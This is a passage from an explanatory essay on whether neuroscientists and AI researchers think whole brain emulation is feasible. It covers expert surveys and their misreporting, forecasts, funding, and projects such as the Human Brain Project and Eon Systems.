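Participants were more divided on whether a static record of a brain could be enough. While 45.6% agreed that a perfect static record, down to the state of each biomolecule, would in principle let scientists read out at least one specific memory, such as a password or the route through a maze, 32.1% disagreed. When participants could choose what else might be necessary, 46.5% picked recordings of changing neural activity and 43.0% picked information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

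### What does the 40% refer to?

The survey's best-known result, a median probability of 40%, depends on several assumptions. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues described aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, a laboratory method that fixes a brain's structure with chemicals before storing it at a very low temperature, and told participants to assume that it had worked perfectly. They also asked participants to imagine having "a detailed static structural map of an individual animal's brain" made from that preserved brain, along with plenty of recordings from other members of the species but none from that animal.

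Participants estimated how likely it is that someone could, in theory, use all this to make an emulation that accurately reproduces the original animal's long-term memory behaviour. The median answer was 40%, and it rose to 62% when participants imagined also having recordings from the same animal.

The 40% figure is the estimated chance that a preserved brain contains enough information to emulate it. It doesn't cover whether anyone will build the scanner, pay for the work or have the computing power, or whether emulation is possible by any method. A neuroscientist who thinks recordings from the living brain are essential might give a low number here and still expect emulation to succeed. However, the more favourable scenario would be hard to arrange for a person, because researchers can record so few human neurons at once.

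Participants were divided on a related question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around two peaks, one near 10% and the other near 75%, so the median doesn't represent either cluster well. A statistical test supported the existence of two separate groups. Participants' answers to this question correlated strongly with their answers to the emulation question.

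Expertise doesn't explain the disagreement. The engram researchers gave a median estimate of 30% for decoding some memories, compared with 50% for the COSYNE group, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance. Participants who rated themselves as experts in neural modelling were not clearly more optimistic than others. Older participants tended to give slightly lower estimates.

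The strongest relationship in the data was between participants' own estimates for decoding memories and their guesses about what other neuroscientists would say. The correlation was 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly. Both sceptics and optimists tended to think that their colleagues agreed with them. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's impression, even a neuroscientist's, of what most neuroscientists think about the subject.

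### How the press misread it

BroBible's *Neuroscientists Think We Will Be Able To Upload Our Brain* reported that "40 percent of the neuroscientists also predicted uploading". But 40% was the median probability the neuroscientists gave, not the share who predicted it. If ten neuroscientists each give something a 40% chance, the median is 40%, but all ten think it probably won't happen. BroBible also wrote that the upload would include the person's consciousness, whereas the survey defined an emulation by its internal causal structure and its behaviour.

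Gizmodo's *This survey asked neuroscientists if memories can be extracted from the dead* made a smaller mistake. It correctly described the 40% as a probability, but said it was the probability of one day emulating a human brain. The survey question was about an animal, and the emulation had to come from a preserved brain.

Zeleznikow-Johnston's later summary, in *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying*, is also less precise than the survey. He writes that the typical respondent gave a 40% probability that a well-preserved brain keeps its long-term memories "and could eventually be uploaded". This combines the questions about decoding some memories and making an emulation, and "could eventually" sounds more like a forecast than the survey's wording did.

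Answers to a separate question about dates show that many participants thought a human emulation would probably happen eventually. Their share may well be more than 40%, so the error in the press doesn't necessarily exaggerate how many neuroscientists expect emulation.

### When do neuroscientists expect it?

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked participants when someone would first emulate a worm (*C. elegans*), a mouse and a human. For each species, participants gave the years by which they would be 10%, 50% and 90% confident that this would have happened. The table shows the median years.

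| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

In 2024 the median participant expected the worm's emulation to take another 21 years, which is surprisingly long for such a small and well-mapped nervous system. Participants can't have thought that computing power was the obstacle. The definition of success was strict, since the emulation's behaviour had to be indistinguishable from the original's. The date is also a little suspect because Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" whenever anyone asks, and 21 years is close to that.

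The median participant gave human brain emulation only a 10% chance of success by 2075, and so a very small chance by the early 2040s. The median date for a human emulation is more than 75 years after 2048, when $1,000 may buy enough arithmetic to simulate a human-sized spiking network. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but these dates make most sense if participants thought the main obstacles were biological.

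The year is approximate because participants had to pick the nearest of a fixed set of years: every ten years from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150 and 2200. Anyone whose real estimate was between about 2110 and 2137 would have chosen 2125. The only option after 2200 was "never", so someone who expected a human emulation in 2400 had no good answer.

The researchers don't explain how they counted answers of "never", and this could change what the median means. If they treated "never" as later than 2200, then at least half of all participants thought emulation would be as likely as not by 2125. If they left those answers out, the median applies only to people who gave a year.

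Müller and Bostrom did leave out "never" answers when they calculated the median for a similar question, which asked for the year by which respondents would be 90% sure of human-level machines. Of 170 respondents, 28 answered "never", and the published median of 2075 covers the other 142. So only about 71 people, or 42% of all respondents rather than half, need have given that year or an earlier one. The effect on the neuroscientists' median is probably modest unless many more of them chose "never". Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues have published the individual answers, so other researchers can recalculate the dates with or without the "never" answers.

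In the same data, only 10.3% of respondents put the chance of anyone ever emulating a human brain below 10%. This doesn't show that the rest expect emulation, since someone who gives it a 10% chance still thinks it probably won't happen.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues suggest that recent work on the fruit fly may have encouraged participants. Shiu and colleagues' model of the fly brain appeared in the issue of *Nature* dated 3 October 2024, the day the main COSYNE invitations went out. In written comments, some participants described their own answers as "wild speculation", and several were unsure what should count as an emulation.

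### Do the researchers' interests matter?

Two of the three researchers work for organisations that preserve brains. In a preprint of the paper, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues disclose that McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, a non-profit. Kendziorra is chief executive of Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that offers preservation, and owns shares in it. CryoDAO, a Swiss research association, funded the survey with a grant, and Kendziorra sat on its board. Zeleznikow-Johnston has no such position, but in 2024 he published a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*.

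All three therefore have some stake in whether people think preserved brains keep their memories. There is no sign that this distorted the data, and they reported results that don't help their case, such as the lower median among engram researchers. It more likely influenced which questions they asked and how they framed them. They had participants read a page of background they had written before each part, and asked them to assume that preservation had gone perfectly. Different background reading might have changed the 40% figure.

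The predicted dates seem less affected by this problem, since they don't depend on preservation. Different wording probably wouldn't change the order of the three species or the long wait for humans, though it might change the precise years. Having researchers without these connections repeat the survey at a broader neuroscience conference would be more useful than analyzing this one further.

### What AI researchers expected before 2014

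The older polls of AI researchers are mainly of historical interest. One surveyed participants at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. The organisers never published the full results, but Müller and Bostrom obtained them and published a selection.

One question was about when people would first understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. Of the 89 people who answered, 25 thought this would happen within 25 years (by 2031) or had happened already, and 19 said never. Nearly three-quarters of respondents didn't expect the necessary understanding by 2031, six years after Kurzweil's date for effective models of most of the brain. But the question was about understanding the brain's principles, so someone who answered "never" could still think that copying a brain without understanding it would work.

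Sandberg and Bostrom came closer to asking about emulation. In January 2011 they handed out a paper questionnaire at a conference run by their own institute and got back 35 forms, a response rate of about 41%. They asked how similar the first human-level machine would be to the human brain. Of the 32 people who answered, eight chose the closest option, labelled "whole brain emulation" or "uploading". Twelve expected a machine substantially inspired by biology, and twelve expected something completely artificial. With so few answers, the result is not significantly different from an even three-way split.

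A quarter is high compared with later surveys, but the respondents were attending a conference on machine intelligence at one of the few institutes that studied emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom advise taking the results "with a large grain of salt".

They also asked for milestones that would make participants expect human-level machines within five years. Eight of the 24 replies mentioned emulating or uploading a brain or an animal, such as a mouse, dog or monkey. These participants seem to have thought that human-level intelligence would soon follow an emulated mammal. The neuroscientists in 2024 put about 60 years between emulating a mouse and emulating a human. That is a large gap, although the two groups were answering different questions, since a human-level machine needn't be an emulated human.

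Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group in 2012 and 2013. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose as many as they liked from a list of 17 options. Here are some of the results:

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Algorithms discovered by studying the brain | 42.0% |
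| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large collections of data | 35.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Nothing will ever work | 17.8% |

Emulation tied for ninth place. It was less popular than another approach based on neuroscience, using algorithms learned from the brain. Respondents could choose several answers, so the 29% figure for emulation overstates how many thought it would be the main route.

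The overall figure hides a large difference between groups:

| Group | Responses | Response rate | Share choosing emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 46% |
| The 100 most-cited AI researchers | 29 | 29% | 0% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 | 49% | not published |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | not published |

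The two missing figures can be roughly estimated as one combined figure. About 49 people gave this answer (29.0% of all responses), including about 33 of the 72 from the Oxford conferences (46%) and none of the most-cited researchers. That leaves about 16 of the 69 people in the other two groups, or about 23%.

So two-thirds of the support for emulation came from people who had attended conferences on building general AI, at the university where Sandberg and Bostrom had written their roadmap. The most-cited researchers are a better guide to mainstream opinion in AI at the time. There were only 29 of them, but if a tenth of such researchers had favoured emulation, the chance that none of the 29 would choose it is:

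0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.05, or about 5%

The true share was therefore probably below 10%. These respondents also had little professional expertise in neuroscience. Across the four groups, 107 gave computer science as their main discipline and only three gave biology, physiology or neuroscience, according to the results page on PT-AI, the philosophy conference's website.

No later large survey of AI researchers seems to offer a comparable figure for emulation, so we can't tell how opinion has changed during the recent boom in machine learning. Caviola and Saad recommend a 2025 survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues to readers who want a larger and more representative sample than theirs. But its questions were about when AI systems might have subjective experience, and an AI system needn't be modelled on a brain.

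### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates come from Metaculus, a site that combines forecasts from anyone who submits one. On its question *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route*, the combined probability was 1.5% from 429 forecasters and later fell to 1% from 434. Emulation counts as first only if somebody creates a functioning emulated human from a simulated connectome before any other digital system matches most core human abilities.

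These forecasters clearly reject the fourth belief, but their forecast isn't evidence against the other three. The question is whether emulation will arrive before human-level AI, so forecasters who expect such AI soon will give emulation almost no chance of coming first, however feasible they think it is. Metaculus will also declare the result ambiguous if neither has arrived by the start of 2060, so the 1% leaves out futures in which both take longer.

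Metaculus forecasters expect brain emulation earlier than neuroscientists do. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) has a median of November 2073 from 173 forecasters, about half a century before the neuroscientists' estimate of 2125. One possible reason is that people who forecast AI expect it to speed up other research, as some of Caviola and Saad's participants argued it would for emulation. Neuroscientists may have given less weight to this idea, or more weight to the difficulty of the biology. The forecasters' backgrounds are unknown, so their earlier date shouldn't count as a correction of the neuroscientists' estimate.

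Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in early 2025 about "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers who study digital minds, 18 people in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The table gives the respondents' median estimates.

| Type of system | Could have experiences in principle | Will be the first digital mind |
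|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 15% |
| Machine-learning systems | 70% | 50% |
| Others, such as neuromorphic or quantum computers | 85% | 10% |
| No digital mind will ever exist | not applicable | 20% |

Participants thought brain simulations were the most likely of the three to be conscious in principle, but gave them a much smaller chance of coming first. The 88% mostly reflects the view that a computer reproducing the relevant workings of a conscious brain would probably be conscious too. It is little evidence of whether anyone can build such a computer.

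The 15% is compatible with the 1% on Metaculus, because a machine-learning system could match every human ability without having any experiences. In that case human-level AI would arrive first without emulation, and a brain simulation might still be the first digital mind. One participant similarly suggested that emulations will come first only if attempts to create conscious machine-learning systems stop making progress.

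Several participants who expected emulation to be late cited the need for better brain scanning and more computing power, and the disappointing record of large brain-simulation projects. Some thought emulations would come in the distant future, after human-level AI, if at all. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. That bias would tend to raise estimates for digital minds in general, but it doesn't obviously favour machine learning over brain simulation.

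Two other surveys cover related topics but are not evidence about emulation. The PhilPapers survey of philosophers includes a question on whether a person would survive mind uploading, which they can answer without any view on whether the technology will ever exist. *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying* reports a survey of 334 American doctors on how likely preservation is to work and which medical steps they would endorse.

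### Has anyone asked whether it will be cheap?

None of these expert surveys asked whether the computing for a brain simulation will be affordable. The closest result is that 37.3% of Müller and Bostrom's respondents chose faster hardware as an important contribution to human-level machines, but this is an opinion about hardware's usefulness, not its price. These surveys therefore neither support nor contradict Kurzweil's remark that many observers accepted his hardware forecast.

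In the public Metaculus forecast *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*, people estimate what an hour of the emulation's subjective time will cost to run. As of June 2026, the median was $5,306, with a middle range from about $90 to $236,000. An earlier copy of the forecast showed a median of $7,223 and an 8.8% chance that the cost would be more than $1 billion. Only 41 people have made a forecast since the question opened in 2019.

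Their median of $5,306 is close to the price of renting 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for an hour in late 2026, roughly $4,800. But in the other Metaculus forecast, the first emulation runs in about 2073, when computing should be far cheaper. If rental prices followed the slower of Epoch AI's two trends until then, halving every 2.46 years, $5,306 would rent about 6 × 10²³ FLOP/s for an hour, 60 times the roadmap's figure for electrophysiology. Either the forecasters expected an emulation to need a very detailed model, or they expected prices to fall more slowly, or the two groups of forecasters didn't coordinate their assumptions.

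In any case, $5,306 an hour isn't cheap. It is about a hundred times the $50-an-hour human wage that Grace used as a benchmark.

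## How much of neuroscience is working towards brain emulation?

The number of people working on brain emulation is a useful second check, alongside surveys, on whether the idea is mainstream, because choosing a research topic takes far more commitment than answering a questionnaire. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Counting everyone in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, they get at most about 5,000. They say the numbers are hard to estimate, so both figures are informed guesses.

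The Society for Neuroscience, the field's largest professional body, has more than 30,000 members. If all 500 emulation researchers belonged to it, they would be less than 2% of the membership. Their share of all neuroscientists is probably smaller, since many neuroscientists never join the society and some of the 500 are likely to be engineers or programmers. The larger figure of 5,000 would be about a sixth of the membership, but it presumably includes many people whose work would help emulation whether or not they care about it.

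### The billion-euro attempt

Human brain simulation once received much more funding. In 2005 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project to build a detailed digital model of rodent brain tissue. In a 2009 TED talk he said it was possible to build a human brain in ten years.

Four years later the European Union backed a version of that plan, the Human Brain Project, which launched in 2013 and which Markram led. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons puts the project's budget at roughly €1 billion over a decade.

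Within a year, many of Europe's neuroscientists were publicly protesting against the project. In July 2014, 154 researchers sent an open letter to the European Commission, and by September about 750 had signed. The organisers included Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon and Alexandre Pouget of the University of Geneva. The immediate cause was a plan to drop a group of cognition laboratories from the core of the project in the next funding round. The signatories argued that the approach was too narrow, the project would probably miss its goals, and its management lacked openness. They wanted an independent review and threatened to boycott the project's partner funding if the Commission ignored them.

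Some of the criticism came from people who build brain models. Peter Dayan, who directed the computational neuroscience unit at University College London, called a large-scale simulation of the human brain radically premature. That objection is about timing and priorities, so someone could sign the letter and still think that emulation will work one day.

A mediation committee largely sided with the critics in 2015. The project then dissolved the three-person executive committee to which Markram belonged, brought back cognitive research, and concentrated on shared tools and databases. It ended in September 2023, after spending about €600 million. It had not produced the simulated human brain that Markram had promised, but it had produced a detailed three-dimensional atlas of the human brain and an online research platform called EBRAINS. It had also supported neuromorphic computers such as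 SpiNNaker and the region-level models now in an epilepsy trial.

Blue Brain, which continued separately until 2024, got as far as modelling parts of a rat's brain. Schons mentions one model with 4.2 million neurons, which he describes as less than 10% of the whole brain. By his other figures, 70 million neurons in a mouse and about three times as many in a rat, it is only about 2%.

Schons writes that the work produced useful tools and data, but that several goals were "harder to reach than expected". Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, writes that earlier attempts such as the Human Brain Project "fell largely flat". Tangermann's harsher judgment seems right about the original goal but unfair to the atlas and the software.

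The episode also shows that budgets don't always reflect scientific opinion. In 2013 simulating the human brain was one of the best-funded goals in European science, but hundreds of neuroscientists turned out to think the project was a poor use of the money.

### What the big new projects are building

Stanford University launched a brain-modelling project in November 2026 that does not attempt emulation. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of imaging data, which it hopes to collect from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each. Private donors are paying for the work, and Stanford won't disclose how much. When Chan (2026) reported on the project in *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*, the team was still waiting for ethics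 approval to recruit participants.

The plan depends on combining two kinds of scanner. A powerful MRI machine shows where brain activity occurs to within about a millimetre, but is too slow to track its timing. A wearable helmet detects the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce, with millisecond timing, but is poor at showing where they came from. In the first of ten planned rounds of experiments, people will watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgements and describe what they experienced, with each scanner recording them in turn. The model will learn to predict the recordings. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) promises to test the model on conditions left out of the training data and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models.

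Russell Poldrack, one of the Stanford researchers, told Chan that the aim is "a large artificial neural network model". Zanichelli and colleagues would call this a simulation, in their narrow sense of the word. The scanners couldn't supply the data for a cell-by-cell model anyway. A cubic millimetre of grey matter and its surroundings holds about 130,000 neurons on average, going by the figures for Fudan University's Digital Brain. Zanichelli and colleagues give non-invasive scans limited coverage in their survey because such scans lack the detail that emulation requires.

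The Stanford team hopes to get around part of this limit. It hypothesises that a model forced to match both kinds of scan, as well as people's behaviour, will show brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". There is good reason to doubt this, because models with different internal workings can produce the same recordings.

The Stanford project overlaps with emulation in one respect. Daniel Yamins, another of its researchers, wants the model to predict where doctors should intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one. Predicting the effects of interventions is also one of the harder tests of an emulation. If the model succeeds, it could pass part of that test without copying individual neurons.

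Other recent projects take the same predictive approach. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes a model that predicts how the human brain responds to almost any sight or sound. *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research* (Bai, 2025) describes one that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex respond to images. Both models, like the Stanford project, have been called "digital twins", which makes it easy to mistake them for copies of a brain.

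In MIT CSAIL's *Using Deep Learning to Uncover the Brain*, MIT graduate student Christopher Wang describes this as a change of strategy. The "old dream", he says, was to understand the brain well enough to write down what it does and then program a machine to do the same. Researchers now train a model from scratch on the brain's inputs and outputs. Kurzweil's 2005 argument relied on something close to the old dream. If Wang is right about the trend, some researchers have moved away from Kurzweil's approach, but not towards emulation.

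### Mapping mice without promising to emulate them

Connectome projects are much closer to what emulation needs. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse wiring diagram by 2033, according to Asimov Press. A thirtieth of a mouse brain is about 17 cubic millimetres, while the largest piece of rodent brain imaged in this detail so far is about one cubic millimetre.

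Researchers want maps of the brain's wiring for many reasons, such as learning how circuits compute and what goes wrong in disease. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* gives the organisation's mission as making connectomics possible "at the scale of whole mammalian brains", with radically cheaper technology. Someone could work on that mission without any opinion about emulation. The same is true of the groups at Harvard, Google Research and Janelia who made the zebrafish recordings behind ZAPBench and then imaged the same fish's brain for mapping. Their work has cost more than $10 million since 2019 and has produced some of the most useful data that emulation researchers have.

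Counting only the people who call themselves emulation researchers misses other relevant work, but the people doing that other work don't necessarily expect it to lead to a human emulation.

### The groups that do aim at emulation

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, invites readers of its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* to follow the company "as we emulate the first human brain". Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, spoke at the 2023 workshop on emulation, and one of its advisers, Anders Sandberg, co-wrote the 2008 roadmap. Zanichelli and colleagues thank both men in their acknowledgements, which suggests how small this community is.

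In 2026 Eon announced that it had connected an emulation of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the virtual fly performed several behaviours, and that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But the brain model is based on one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. The new part is the link between brain and body, which Eon hadn't released when the article was published. Shiu's model stops at the motor neurons, so the link has to turn their activity into coordinated leg movements. Until outsiders can inspect the code, they can't tell how much of the fly's walking comes from its wiring and how much from the software that moves its legs.

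Some coverage overstated the evidence. Türkiye Gazetesi ran the headline *İlk kez bir canlının beyni bilgisayara yüklendi* ("A living creature's brain has been uploaded to a computer for the first time"). In the same article, experts point out that Eon ran a static map of a fly's brain in a physics simulator and did not upload any individual fly's thoughts.

Eon's funding is also small for what it wants to do. Untapped Ventures, one of its investors, describes a seed round of $3.5 million. Schons estimates that the first convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion, nearly 300 times as much. Eon may raise more, but a two-year deadline for emulating a mouse brain looks very hard to meet, given that the public programme hopes to have mapped a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

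Carboncopies, a non-profit, also has whole brain emulation as its mission. It now thinks the main difficulty has moved from collecting data to building and validating working models from the data, and it runs a "Brain Emulation Challenge" to work on that. Schons thinks the central problem is still getting the data needed to set each neuron's properties. So even people who want emulation disagree about what to do next.

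### What individual researchers expect

The table lists what some researchers have said. The six from MIT's McGovern Institute for Brain Research answered a question about uploading consciousness, in the institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, so their answers cover more than whether emulation is feasible.

| Researcher | Position | View | Main difficulty named |
|---|---|---|---|
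| Maximilian Schons | Led the 2025 survey of the field | First human emulation by the late 2040s, or decades later | Data from living brains, and money |
| Ila Fiete | MIT professor | Transferring consciousness "could be possible" | Nobody knows what most circuits do |
| Alan Jasanoff | MIT professor | Hard to imagine now, but "never say never" | Explaining why experiences feel like anything |
| Davy Deng | PhD student | The worm is the most promising place to start | A wiring diagram alone holds too little information |
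| Jeffrey Brown | PhD student | Serious attempts would be valuable for neuroscience | No agreement on what is good enough |
| Catherine Liang | PhD student | May happen if consciousness depends mainly on functional organisation | Unknown level of detail |
| Caitlin Lienkaemper | Postdoctoral researcher | A very detailed simulation could in theory be conscious | No trusted way to measure consciousness |
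| Thomas Nowotny | Professor at the University of Sussex | Brain-sized simulations aren't simulations of the brain | People can't build brains |

None of the MIT researchers calls brain emulation impossible or gives a date for emulating a human brain. But they are far from a random sample. Three, including Fiete herself, work in Fiete's laboratory, and two work in Edward Boyden's, where Deng is trying to build a digital brain from data on small animals.

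Deng says that when he mentions whole brain emulation in Silicon Valley, people lean forward, but in Boston he tends to get suspicious looks. Boston has one of the world's largest concentrations of neuroscientists, so his anecdote suggests that the idea is more respectable among technologists than among neuroscientists.

Schons is the only one in the table who gives dates. He expects a well-validated emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, in three to eight years. If that succeeds, he thinks a mouse could follow in the 2030s and a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions of dollars. He calls these figures optimistic and allows another 20 to 50 years for the human, which would put it between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Even the end of that range is more than 25 years before the median date of 2125 in the survey of neuroscientists.

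He also expects the first human emulation to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many brains. So even if his forecast comes true on time, it wouldn't support Kurzweil's expectation that someone will upload a particular person's brain in the early 2040s. He doesn't count on AI to speed up every part of the work either, because much of it involves handling tissue, and chemistry limits how fast that can be done.

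An Allen Institute article from May 2026 makes a stronger claim than Schons about what other people think. It states that scientists now believe human brain emulation is "a matter of when, not if", and likely a few decades away. The article cites no survey. A member of the institute's communications staff wrote it, mainly about the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, which Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-authored. As a description of neuroscientists in general, "a few decades" conflicts with the median date in the neuroscience survey, though some scientists no doubt believe emulation is that close.

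Sceptics often point out that nobody has emulated the worm, even though its wiring has been mapped. Schons replies that the worm is harder to study than it looks. While it crawls, its head swings nearly twice its own width every second and its body twists into shapes that no current software can follow. As a result, the best recordings of freely moving worms capture less than a third of the neurons. This is a fair explanation for the delay, but it offers little reassurance about humans, whose neurons are even harder to record. Deng agrees with the sceptics that wiring isn't enough, so he wants to add chemical information about each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

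### Why might the field be so small?

Only about a tenth of the neuroscientists surveyed put the chance of human brain emulation below 10%. If they are even roughly typical of the field, few of the many neuroscientists who don't work on emulation are staying away because they think it's hopeless.

Doubt about the timing explains more of researchers' reluctance to work on emulation. A researcher who expects success around 2125 has little reason to make it a personal goal, since nobody working today would live to see it. Students need results within a few years and laboratories have to renew their grants, so it makes sense to study one circuit or one disease instead. The Human Brain Project probably strengthened that caution by showing the risk of promising a simulated brain by a certain date.

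Schons and his colleagues estimate that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. He estimates that emulating one human brain would cost several times that, so no funding agency could pay for it out of an ordinary neuroscience budget, whatever its scientists believed about emulation.

That excuse doesn't work for small animals. Schons thinks about $100 million would pay for a serious attempt at an insect or a young fish, which is little more than 1% of the ten-year total, and he was still asking for it in 2026. If emulation were a widely shared priority, someone would probably have funded it by now. Another explanation is that emulation needs years of coordinated engineering, while university laboratories mostly run on short grants for separate projects. For that reason, Zanichelli and colleagues want new organisations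 with reliable long-term funding. But connectomics faced much the same obstacle, and funders found ways to support it because many neuroscientists wanted the maps.
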